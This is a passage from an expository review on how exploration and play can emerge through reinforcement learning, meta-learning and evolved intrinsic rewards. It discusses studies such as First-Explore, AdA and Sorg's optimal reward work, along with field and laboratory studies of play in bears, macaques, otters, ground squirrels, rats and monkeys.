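Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on long recordings of uniformly random actions, so it never had to gather its own data. The recordings included the results of every lever and of many routes across the ice, and Q-learning can learn from actions the agent didn't choose. Random actions also had to produce the first arrivals at the goal, a step where many of the learners described earlier got stuck.

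The researchers used random play again at test time, filling the agent's memory with random episodes before it acted. They don't specify whether these episodes came from the task the agent would be tested on. If they did, some of the exploring was done before the test began. A test that started with an empty memory would give clearer evidence.

In one Frozen Lake grid, they also recorded where the agent spent its time over ten runs. In the first three episodes, 85% of its steps were on the starting square and the square below it, and it never reached the goal. Later it spread out somewhat more and began to find the goal. Rentschler and Roberts describe this as wide exploration that narrows with experience, though they mention that the agent wastes a lot of time walking into walls.

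The experiments show that reward alone can teach an agent to act well on a recurring task, if the agent has a memory and is supplied with varied experience. The paper's title claims more. An agent that explored only as much as its greedy objective led it to might never collect the experience that this one was given.

### When exploring costs reward first

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed how that can happen. Take the two options again, with ten tries. Suppose that after testing the unknown option the agent picks the better one with probability q on each later try. Exploring then earns

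0.3 + 9 × (0.15 + 0.5q)

This exceeds the 5 from the known option only if q is above about 0.74. An untrained agent that chooses at random has a q of 0.5 and would earn 3.9. Adding more tries barely lowers the threshold, because q must exceed 0.7 however many there are. Early in training, exploring therefore lowers the agent's total, so the agent learns to explore less. Once it has stopped exploring, it cannot learn how to use what exploring would reveal.

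Norman and Clune found this failure in three settings. In the first, one lever always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged zero, though some were much better. Four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the safe lever and collected exactly 50 in 100 pulls. When the safe lever gave nothing, agents trained with the same method learned to explore and did well, even though this version offered less reward. In the second setting, a grid with hidden rewards and larger hidden penalties, RL² agents learned to barely move. In the third, a first-person maze, they turned on the spot and scored zero.

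A curiosity bonus did not solve the problem. HyperX, which adds a reward for novelty and withdraws it during training, scored −0.2 in the grid and 0.07 in the maze. The bonus can bring an agent to new places, but the agent still learns from the penalties there to stay away.

First-Explore, their own method, trains two policies. One is trained to maximize reward in the current episode. The other is trained to produce episodes that help the first policy do better than before, and it isn't penalized for earning little reward itself. After training, the researchers test how many exploration episodes to run before switching to the first policy. The combination averaged 127.7 with the safe lever, against 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. It scored 2.0 in the grid, against 0.2 for RL², and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

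First-Explore's design resembles Byrnes's songbird, which needs one signal for singing well and another for deciding to practise. Both of First-Explore's signals come from the task's own reward, so neither rewards novelty itself. But a person decided to score exploration separately, and the method's success depended on that decision. Wang and colleagues' agent did learn to give up reward for information with a single policy, perhaps because its entropy bonus kept it exploring for long enough, or because the information led to much more reward than the agent gave up to get it.

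### Language agents with several attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. Their agent has up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting point. After each failure, it writes a short reflection that it can read during the next attempt. Training credits each action with later reward from the same attempt and discounted reward from later attempts. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary methods, using the same number of attempts but making each one independent. The table gives the share of tasks solved by their agent and by the best of the ordinary methods.

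| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | Meta | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | Meta | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Simulated online shop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | Meta | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, the meta-trained agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its second. This fits an agent that gives up some early success to gain information. Nothing in Sokoban is hidden, so the gain there probably comes from learning from mistakes instead.

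The best discount factor across attempts depended on the task. It was 0.6 in Sokoban and the shop, and 0.9 in Minesweeper. The calculation with two options shows why the discount can matter. Over three tries with a discount of 0.9, exploring is worth 1.41 and the known option 1.36. With a discount of 0.6, exploring is worth 0.92 and the known option 0.98, so the known option becomes the better choice.

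It is harder to tell how much of this exploration the training created. The original model tried the widest variety of moves, and meta-training preserved more of that variety than ordinary training did. The form of the memory also made a large difference. When the meta-trained agent's memory held only a record of its moves, without reflections, it solved 34.8% of the Sokoban tasks, fewer than the agent with ordinary training. Because ordinary training used independent attempts, the comparison also doesn't separate the skill of making an informative first attempt from the skill of using a failed one well.

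Another way to reduce the penalty for exploring is to change which attempts count toward the agent's reward. *MAGE* (2026) trains a language agent over a series of games against the same opponent, using the reward from the final game. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information, with an option to set the reward for chosen exploration episodes to zero. With this option, as in First-Explore, the agent is not penalized for poor results in those episodes.

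Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, score an agent by the best of several tries instead of the total. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1, and there is a 75% chance that it is the right-hand one. An agent scored on one try should always pull the right-hand lever. If the better of two tries counts, repeating the same lever gains nothing, and the best policy is to pull the right-hand one only 75% of the time. The agent varies its behaviour without remembering anything, so not every kind of exploration requires memory. In a set of simplified Atari games, the method did better than PPO with an entropy bonus. The method uses no such bonus, but someone still had to choose to count only the best try.

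### Who provides the tasks

In all of this work, people chose the tasks and arranged for them to recur. The largest experiment, DeepMind's AdA, shows most clearly how much this matters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the agent, which acts in a simulated 3D world where objects combine according to rules that may be hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. The agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six attempts at each, and received reward only while it satisfied the task's goal.

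With its weights fixed, AdA improved over repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. It tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it faster. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. But it failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

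Choosing tasks at random from the pool worked badly, because most were too hard or too easy for AdA to learn anything from them. The researchers tried two automatic filters, and both led to far better results than random selection. The first compared AdA's score on a task with that of an agent that did nothing. The second kept the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. For its first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a smaller agent the team had already trained.

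It is uncertain whether AdA would give up reward to explore. Norman and Clune point out that its makers describe it as always maximising the return of the current attempt. On its first attempt at a new task, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so it apparently gave up little reward by experimenting.

How an agent explores also depends on the tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of levers whose probabilities of reward always added up to one, so every pull gave information about both levers. These agents did well on similar pairs, but on levers with unrelated probabilities they did worse than agents trained on such levers.

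The best recent evidence of wider transfer is from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and a reward equal to the number of successes, then tested the models on mazes and Mastermind. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 and did far better than it did with ordinary training. Mastermind is new to these models but fairly similar to Wordle, since both involve working out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. The maze is a better test because none of the training games involves finding a way through a space.

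A child's tasks recur without a designer, because blocks fall the same way every day and her hands stay the same. But AdA's six attempts at a task take at most four minutes altogether, and training repeated such series far more times than a childhood allows. These experiments also don't cover the slow physical practice that stacking blocks requires, because an agent that has found the informative lever or the exit only has to remember it, and its weights never change during the task.

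## Experiments in which the reward itself is evolved or learned

In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer process adjusts an agent's weights, so it can directly build in a way of exploring. An outer process can instead adjust only the reward and leave each agent to learn its behaviour during its own life. Researchers produced the agent that opens empty boxes this way, and similar experiments show what kinds of reward such a search finds and how much experience it needs.

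### Searching for a reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the optimal reward framework for finding r\*, the reward function whose learners have the highest average fitness. The average is taken over the environments an agent may be born into and the chance events within a lifetime. The agent learns only from its reward, not from its fitness score. To find r\*, the researchers give each candidate reward function to many copies of the same learner, run the copies in different environments, and keep the function with the highest average fitness.

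The candidates always include *fitness-based* rewards, which depend only on whether the agent has just done what the fitness score counts. If the score counts meals, for instance, a fitness-based reward has one value for the step after a meal and another for every other step. Since the optimal reward is the best of all the candidates, by definition it can't do worse than the fitness-based ones. The experiments are useful for showing how much better it does and what other behavior it encourages.

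### Practising on empty boxes

The 2009 paper included the boxes experiment, which Singh and colleagues described in more detail in 2010. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and every closed box contained food. In the step condition, described earlier, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half. Each candidate reward function was a list of seven numbers, one for each combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The table shows the best lists, along with the best fitness-based list for the step condition.

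| Situation | Best, food throughout | Best, food only in second half | Best fitness-based, food only in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
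| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the fitness-based reward, the agent receives −0.01 on every step of the empty first half. Opening a box earns the same reward as walking into a wall, so the agent learns nothing useful about either.

With the best reward function, opening a box raises the agent's reward by 0.04. An agent that never opens a box can expect a discounted total of −0.05/(1 − 0.99), or −5, while one that opens a box every ten steps can expect about −4.6. The difference is small, but the agent's table passes it back along the route to the boxes just as it would pass back the reward for a meal.

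When food arrives at step 10,000, the agent has already learned the route. It has never eaten. A box with food in it is a new situation, so the table's entries for it are still close to their starting value of zero, while the entries for familiar situations have fallen well below zero. The agent therefore tries its six actions there until it finds that eating brings a reward.

The results fit this account. From step 10,000 onwards, agents with the best reward ate at a nearly constant rate, while agents with the fitness-based reward started slowly and sped up. The fitness-based agents also tended to wait beside one box for it to close. Agents with the best reward ran between the two boxes and ate from both.

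A stronger preference for opening boxes would not have been better. Some other candidate rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents spent less time eating. In the best reward for the step condition, a meal is worth roughly 9 to 14 times as much as opening an empty box, both measured relative to an ordinary hungry step.

The extra reward for opening a box was larger in the constant condition, where agents could eat from the start. So this reward can be useful even without an early period when agents can't eat. The exact values may mean little, though, because the search covered a coarse grid and many of its best candidates may have scored almost the same.

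The outer search could credit practice with improving the agent's skill, which the agent's own table could not do. The search only had to count the meals in each life and compare the totals, without working out which steps of practice had helped.

Searching for a reward also meant finding far fewer numbers than searching for good behaviour would have. The reward has only seven numbers, while the table can have up to 7,776 entries, one for each of six actions in up to 1,296 combinations of position, hunger, boxes and food, although some combinations never occur. The same seven numbers suit every arrangement of the boxes, but no single finished table would suit every agent, because the boxes stand in different corners from one life to the next.

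This is good evidence that success late in life can produce a preference for practice in a learner that has no representation of that success. But the researchers did a lot to make this result possible. They let the reward depend on whether a box was half open, so the search didn't have to identify boxes as potentially relevant. They also tuned how quickly open boxes closed so that running between them would bring more food than waiting beside one.

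The experiment is weaker evidence about general ability, because the agent practises on the same boxes, in the same places, that will later hold its food, and nobody tested it on anything else. Food also arrived halfway through every life used in the search, so the result doesn't apply to successes that no earlier learner has had.

### A taste that replaces memory

The second experiment in the 2010 paper has no period of practice. The agent, drawn as a bird, lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, but the bird can see it only from the same square. As soon as the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

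This bird plans ahead using a model it learns from experience. The model uses only what the bird can observe now, not where it has recently looked. After the bird eats, the model predicts more food in the same place, the one place where the next worm can't be.

The candidate rewards had two parts. One was for eating. The other was for doing something the bird had not done recently in its current position:

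r = β_F · (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Before weighting, the second part is 0.5 if the bird last took the action two steps ago and 0.95 if it last did so 20 steps ago.

The search settled on a β_F of 0.147 and a β_c of 0.989. An action the bird has not taken for 20 steps therefore earns 0.94, more than six times the extra reward for eating a worm. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate an average of 409 worms. Birds that moved at random ate 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they usually got stuck.

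In the boxes experiment, exploring prepares an agent for later, but here the bird has to keep exploring all its life because the worm keeps moving. Its reward for neglected actions leads it to return to corridors it hasn't checked lately. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg and colleagues compared this bird with one that could remember which corridors it had already searched. Over 200,000 steps, the bird rewarded for neglected actions found a worm about every 13 steps, and the bird with the memory found one about every 9. The reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

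### The length of a life

Every bird in that experiment lived for 10,000 steps. In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) varied the agent's lifespan to see how the best reward would change. His agent lives on a six-by-six grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. It can eat a worm for a fitness of 0.04, or carry the worm past some barriers to the fish and use it as bait, which earns a fitness of 1.

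Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find the worms and stay there. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. The agent has to pick up a worm, carry it without eating it, and go back for another after each fish. A random action on the way can ruin the attempt.

Sorg searched for the best reward for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000. Each candidate reward assigned separate values to eating a worm, eating a fish and doing neither. For lifespans shorter than about 12,000 steps, the best reward slightly favoured eating worms and neither rewarded nor punished eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, even though a fish adds 25 times as much fitness as a worm. From 26,000 steps on, it rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms.

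In the middle range, the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward kept it away from fish. An agent that ate a worm at every step for 26,000 steps would collect a total of 1,040. If it instead spent the first 12,000 steps learning to fish and caught nothing, it would need to catch a fish about every 13 steps in the remaining 14,000 to match that total.

Sorg also tried adding the same constant to the original rewards for a fish, a worm and neither, which kept the differences between them. With these rewards, agents did better by fishing only if they lived for at least about 40,000 steps. With unrestricted rewards, agents did better by fishing even with much shorter lives, partly because those rewards made worms unpleasant to eat.

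This supports the view that a long enough life can make a difficult skill worth learning, but it also shows that an outer process that scores whole lives can discourage learning when life is short. The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward encouraged fishing.

### Why the best reward is not fitness itself

Sorg and colleagues attribute these results to the learner's limitations. If an agent has too little time, memory or ability to plan, a reward that differs from the designer's goal can help it do better at that goal.

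To test planning ability, they let the bird see the worm from anywhere in the corridors and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan moved at random, so changing its reward made no difference. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always find a way to the worm, and no other reward did better than a reward for eating. Between those extremes, the extra reward for neglected actions helped, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

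The best reward can also discourage exploration. In another version, a dark room covers two squares that the bird can't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward, which punished the bird for going where its model had made mistakes, raised this to 0.090, almost as much as the bird could eat by taking the best possible route around the room.

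That reward also worked in a different environment, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. It led to 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for the best reward found in that environment and 0.034 for a reward given only for eating. A taste or an aversion can therefore be useful outside the environment where the search found it, at least when the same learner has a similar weakness there.

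A designer might hope to help a limited learner without changing its goal. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, but some lead to faster learning than others, as Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) note in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. A common method, *potential-based shaping*, adds rewards without changing the best behaviour. For many learners, including the boxes agent, this has the same effect as changing the starting values in the value table. Learning gradually erases that effect, so a shaping reward for opening boxes might stop influencing the agent before the food arrived.

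Ordinary added rewards don't have this restriction, but they are easy to get wrong. Sorg describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal. It rode in circles until they also punished it for riding away. An outer search can discard a reward like that because it scores each reward by the agent's fitness over its whole life.

### Would an unlimited learner need it?

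Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, since it could maximise the designer's reward directly. Their planning experiment is consistent with this, but it tests only one kind of limit in one small environment.

The conjecture is almost certainly true under their definition of an unlimited agent, which can be any possible rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far. One of those rules must be the best for the designer's goal, and a different reward could not improve an agent that already follows it.

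But the best rule can contain a lot of knowledge. In the boxes world, an agent rewarded only for eating has a reason to spend 10,000 steps learning its way around empty boxes only if it thinks they may contain food later. It could not work that out from unlimited computing power alone. Evolution could supply the knowledge as a belief about food or, as in the experiment, as a reward for opening boxes.

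People seem to have some inherited tastes and aversions of this kind. Sorg discusses an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whose argument about evolution and utility Singh and colleagues also use. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after being told it is harmless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution gave people this fear because they are not good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal. If the fear were only a belief that snakes are dangerous, better information should remove it, but a built-in aversion can persist.

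Sorg also shows how a designer can derive such a reward from theory. He starts with the Bayes-optimal learner, which takes too much computation to build, and replaces it with an agent that has the same beliefs but plans less thoroughly. Because its planning is limited, this agent doesn't properly account for what it could learn from an action. Sorg restores some of the incentive to learn by adding a curiosity reward that increases with the agent's uncertainty, and he proves that the resulting agent explores efficiently.

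### From eating to play

In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment with thirst, a need that falls somewhere between food and play. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. Only the steps after eating count towards fitness, but an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions in lives of 75,000 steps.

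Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one punished thirst. The best of these gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Some larger penalties made the agent drink so much that it ate too little. Like opening boxes, drinking therefore became rewarding although it added nothing to fitness by itself, but its benefit usually came much sooner.

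Such cases support the researchers' view that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis place rewards on a continuum according to how directly and simply the behaviour is linked to evolutionary success. Eating and drinking are near the extrinsic end, while exploring and playing are near the intrinsic end because their benefits are later, less certain and harder to trace.

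Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares evolved reward to the value function of a backgammon program, which rewards an early move because it predicts a win. Evolution can similarly make play rewarding because play has tended to predict reproductive success. The program learns its predictions from its own games, whereas an animal's tendency to play reflects what happened to its ancestors.

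Barto expects evolution to make features rewarding if they have stayed useful for many generations, but not a place where food happened to be during one animal's life.

The continuum convincingly explains why play and eating can both be rewarding, but it doesn't show that the same kind of reward underlies both. The boxes agent is rewarded for opening a box no matter how often it has done so before, while the bird's reward for an action depends on how recently it took that action. Two rewards can be equally remote from fitness and still lead to quite different behaviour.

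The boxes experiment also leaves open whether intrinsic reward should mainly encourage control or prediction, because its candidate rewards included opening boxes but not better prediction. Barto thinks the main purpose of intrinsic reward is to build skills for controlling the environment, and that prediction matters because it helps with control. He contrasts this with the view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, who puts learning to predict first.

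### The price in lifetimes

The boxes agent could learn to practise within one life because the researchers had already simulated many others. They tested 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In the step condition, that comes to 10.8 million lives of 20,000 steps each, or 216 billion steps. The true total was higher because they repeated the evaluation for several settings of the learning rate and the amount of random exploration.

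A population of 10,000 animals would take 1,080 generations to live that many lives. Evolution doesn't work by testing every candidate on a grid, so 1,080 generations is not an estimate of how long a taste for play took to evolve. But the experiment's search was unusually easy, because it had only seven numbers to set. With 14 numbers and the same average number of options for each, there would be about 2.9 billion candidates instead of 54,000.

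The outer process also learns from a very late reward, one score for each life, so like any learner it can get stuck before its first success. If no candidate reward leads to a meal, all the candidates score zero and the process has no way to choose between them. The boxes experiment avoided this because even agents with fitness-based rewards found some food.

Researchers almost immediately looked for ways to search for reward functions with less computation. Niekum used genetic programming, which builds new reward functions by varying and recombining successful ones. Barto (2010) reports a method that calculates how a small change to the reward would affect fitness, then changes the reward in the direction that increases it. The method started from random reward functions and found ones that performed well in both the boxes world and the world with food and water.

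In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) let an agent improve its own reward during its life. Their method needs no separate set of earlier lives. According to Sorg's thesis, the computation it requires at each step is proportional to the computation the agent was already doing. Sorg later extended the method to larger problems, including the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions.

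*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* builds on this work, since testing every candidate reward function is impractical for larger systems. There too, the best intrinsic reward is the one that leads the agent to the most extrinsic reward. In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo, Singh and Lewis reuse reward functions from earlier tasks when the same agent faces a new task, so that it need not restart its search for a good reward each time.

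The idea of evolving what a learner finds rewarding goes back at least to Ackley and Littman in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman directly evolved *secondary* reward, the kind of evaluation an agent usually has to learn, such as the value of a square on the way to food. The optimal reward framework instead evolves the primary reward and leaves the individual agent to learn these evaluations.

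Improving a reward within one life takes much less experience, but it brings back the original problem of delay. Sorg and colleagues' method needs evidence of how the agent's behaviour affects the designer's reward before it can adjust the agent's own reward. The boxes agent would have no such evidence for its first 10,000 steps, because nothing it did could bring it food. A taste for opening boxes could help during that period only if the agent started life with it.

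## What studies of animal play show

Many biologists think evolution made play rewarding for young animals, much as the search over whole lifetimes made opening boxes rewarding for the boxes agent. If they are right, play should bring a benefit later in life, and young animals should have a separate, immediate motive to play. Researchers have looked for the benefit mostly in wild animals, and for the motive in laboratory monkeys and rats.

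### What counts as play

In 2005 the biologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for play, which have since become widely accepted. *Playing it cool*, a study of Tibetan macaques, gives a version of them:

1. The behaviour has little or no immediate function.
2. The animal does it voluntarily, for its own sake or because it is rewarding.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing, for example by being incomplete or exaggerated.
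4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
5. The animal is relaxed and free from stress.

The definition of play mentions reward, so calling a behaviour play is not evidence that the animal finds it rewarding. Animals play only when relaxed, so sick or frightened ones play less. A link between play and later survival may therefore only reflect good health.

### What play might be for

Researchers have proposed as many as 30 explanations of play, according to Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*. The oldest still in use comes from Karl Groos, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1890s. Groos thought young animals inherit incomplete instincts and perfect them through play. He even suggested that animals have a youth so that they can play. A modern version concerns the body. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information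 Gathering during Subsequent Contests* describes an early idea that play maintains muscles an animal rarely uses but will need for fighting or escape. More recent work suggests play helps muscle fibres and connections in the cerebellum develop while they are still forming.

In 2001 Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed that play trains animals for the unexpected. On their account, a playing animal deliberately puts itself off balance or at a disadvantage, and so learns to recover from falls and surprises. It gains a general ability to cope, which is more like what a child might get from playing with blocks than practice at one adult task is.

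Play may also begin as a use for spare energy. Burghardt's surplus resource theory holds that play appears when a young animal is well fed and protected, and that it may acquire a function later or never. If so, play could have first appeared without any delayed reward, even one that works through selection.

### Animals that play more

Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, used observations from 1985 to 1994 at Pack Creek, Alaska, and found that young bears that played more were more likely to survive to independence. The bears' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers could not fully explain the link. But an observational study can't rule out causes that nobody measured, such as a mild infection that makes a cub both less playful and less likely to survive.

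Feral foals that played more were more likely to survive, and they were in better body condition as yearlings even though they had weaned earlier. But their mothers lost more body condition. Perhaps these mothers gave their foals more milk, which helped the foals both play and survive.

Belding's ground squirrels, which live in mountain meadows in the western United States, do most of their playing in their first two weeks above ground. In *Play behavior and responses to novel situations in juvenile ground squirrels* (2017), Marks, Vizconde and colleagues report that the least playful juveniles explored less in unfamiliar surroundings and improved less at escaping. But according to *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)*, heavier juveniles play more than lighter ones, so size or health might explain both the play and the better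 performance.

In a 2014 study by Scott Nunes, female ground squirrels that had played more as juveniles were more likely to wean a litter the following year. *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels* (Ryan, Kuan and Nunes, 2024) cites this finding, which is the best evidence in this species that play leads to more offspring. Weaning a litter is the right outcome to measure because natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves. But the finding is a correlation, and stronger juveniles may both play more and become more successful mothers.

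Assamese macaques provide the clearest evidence that play has disadvantages. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, watched wild young macaques run, climb and jump in play, measured the food available, and used photographs to track the animals' growth. Macaques that played more acquired motor skills sooner but grew less. Males played more than females and learned faster, but their growth slowed more.

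Even when food was only moderately short, play accounted for up to 50% of the variance in growth. That figure describes differences between individuals and doesn't mean that play halved an animal's growth. It is still strong evidence against the idea that play uses only energy left over from growing. *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate* reports that, in the same group, young macaques with less food played less, grew more slowly and took longer to acquire motor skills.

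*Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, a Göttingen thesis, explains why earlier correlations were unreliable. Well-fed animals may both play more and grow more, which would hide any slowing of growth caused by play. Animals may also play more because they are already skilled.

If play stunts growth and brings no benefit, animals that play less should leave more offspring, and natural selection should make play rarer over the generations. The fact that play persists suggests it has some benefit, but doesn't show what that benefit is.

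### Searches that found no benefit

Lynda Sharpe followed 76 wild meerkats over six years. Allison and colleagues report that the meerkats that play-fought more often did not win more of their play fights. Neither how often they play-fought nor how often they won predicted which animals became dominant. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that play is practice, because play fighting looks so much like rehearsal for real fights. Yellow-bellied marmots may differ, since Ryan and colleagues cite evidence that their early play helps settle ranks that last into adulthood.

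In experiments published in 1980, Tim Caro found that kittens raised with objects to play with became little or no better at dealing with prey than kittens raised without them. But a kitten without toys can still stalk its mother's tail, so the experiments compared more object play with less.

Allison and colleagues studied 50 otters in three British zoos and wildlife parks. Many otters juggle small stones, passing them quickly between their forepaws and sometimes their mouths. The researchers observed each otter for about 12 hours, noting what it was doing every three minutes. They then tested how well the otters could get minced meat out of medicine bottles, toy bricks and cut tennis balls. Otters that juggled more spent longer handling these puzzles, but they were no more likely to succeed (p = 0.77) and no faster when they did (p = 0.92).

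The researchers warn against rejecting the practice theory on this evidence. Many of the older otters had arthritis, which could have hidden any dexterity they had gained. An otter might also have had the dexterity to open a puzzle but not understood how to do it. The test compared otters that already juggled to different degrees, so it gives little evidence about what juggling does for a young otter that is only starting to use its paws.

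Marks and colleagues suggest that a minimum amount of play may be enough to gain some of its benefits. If so, comparing frequent players with moderate ones would not reveal those benefits, even if animals that never played would do badly. Small benefits are also hard to detect. Suppose 50% of animals that play little survive and 55% of those that play a lot do. Researchers would need about 1,600 animals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but natural selection could act on a much smaller difference over many generations. These null results therefore make large benefits to the tested skills less likely, but they do not show that play has no benefits.

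### Preventing play

An experiment that stops some animals from playing avoids the problem that healthier animals play more. Ryan and colleagues ran one with 115 wild juvenile ground squirrels from 21 litters, assigning each litter at random to one of three groups. Whenever squirrels in the first group began to play, an observer walked towards them until they stopped. In the second, someone walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. Nobody disturbed the third group.

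The researchers measured caution by walking towards each squirrel and recording how far away they were when it fled. Over about two weeks this distance grew in all the groups, but significantly less in the squirrels whose play had been interrupted. The distance at which squirrels first noticed someone approaching showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that play contributes to caution. But they interrupted play by walking towards the squirrels at one metre per second and tested caution in the same way, so the squirrels in the interrupted group may have learned that an approaching person does them no harm. The other disturbed group doesn't rule this out, because those squirrels saw people less often and, as the researchers acknowledge, the disturbance was mild.

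Researchers traditionally prevented play in the laboratory by keeping young rats alone. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* that isolation also deprives a rat of all other social contact and causes stress. Many of the older experiments tested rats that were still isolated, and most used only males.

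Marquardt and colleagues instead divided some cages with a clear plastic barrier that had 98 holes. The rats on either side could see, hear, smell and touch each other but could not wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. In one version the separation lasted from day 26 of life to day 40, and in another from day 21 to day 45. All the rats then lived in pairs again and took most of their tests as adults. The experiments used 196 rats.

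The table shows some of the results for males. Each number is an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. An effect size of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Adult behaviour in males | Days separated | Barrier compared with controls | Isolation compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mounts per minute with a female | 26–40 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
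| Fewer mounts in total | 21–45 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| More time near an unfamiliar rat | 26–40 | 1.91 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| More aggressive acts towards an intruder | 21–45 | 0.86 (p = 0.056) | 1.48 |

The effects are large enough to matter but inconsistent. The total number of mounts did not differ significantly after the shorter separation, nor did the rate of mounting after the longer one. The extra interest in other rats appeared only after the shorter separation with a barrier. With so many tests, a few differences could be due to chance. The barrier also confined each rat to half a cage, which reduced its room to move as well as its physical contact.

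Females showed no lasting effects on these measures, although female rats play too. The separation had no effect on memory for objects or recognition of other rats in either sex. These results give little support to the idea that play builds general ability. They fit better with the view that play prepares male rats for dealing with mates and rivals.

*Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes another way of preventing play. Bell and colleagues housed some young rats with siblings and others with adults, which do not play with the young, so the second group had company without play. Ryan and colleagues cite this experiment among several in which play altered the development of the frontal cortex, but a change in the brain is not necessarily a benefit. In another experiment, described in *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, researchers isolated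 young rats for the three weeks in which they would have played most. They expected isolation to worsen the effects of a missing gene, but the consequences were modest.

### Monkeys that solved puzzles for nothing

Even a large later benefit would not explain why a young animal starts to play. In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four caged rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hasp, which a monkey had to undo in the right order. Opening it brought no food. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle already taken apart. After 12 days, the monkeys with the assembled puzzle were much better at solving it than the others. When the researchers later put food in the puzzle, these monkeys did worse. In another experiment that year, Harry Harlow found that two monkeys were still taking a more complicated puzzle apart after ten hours.

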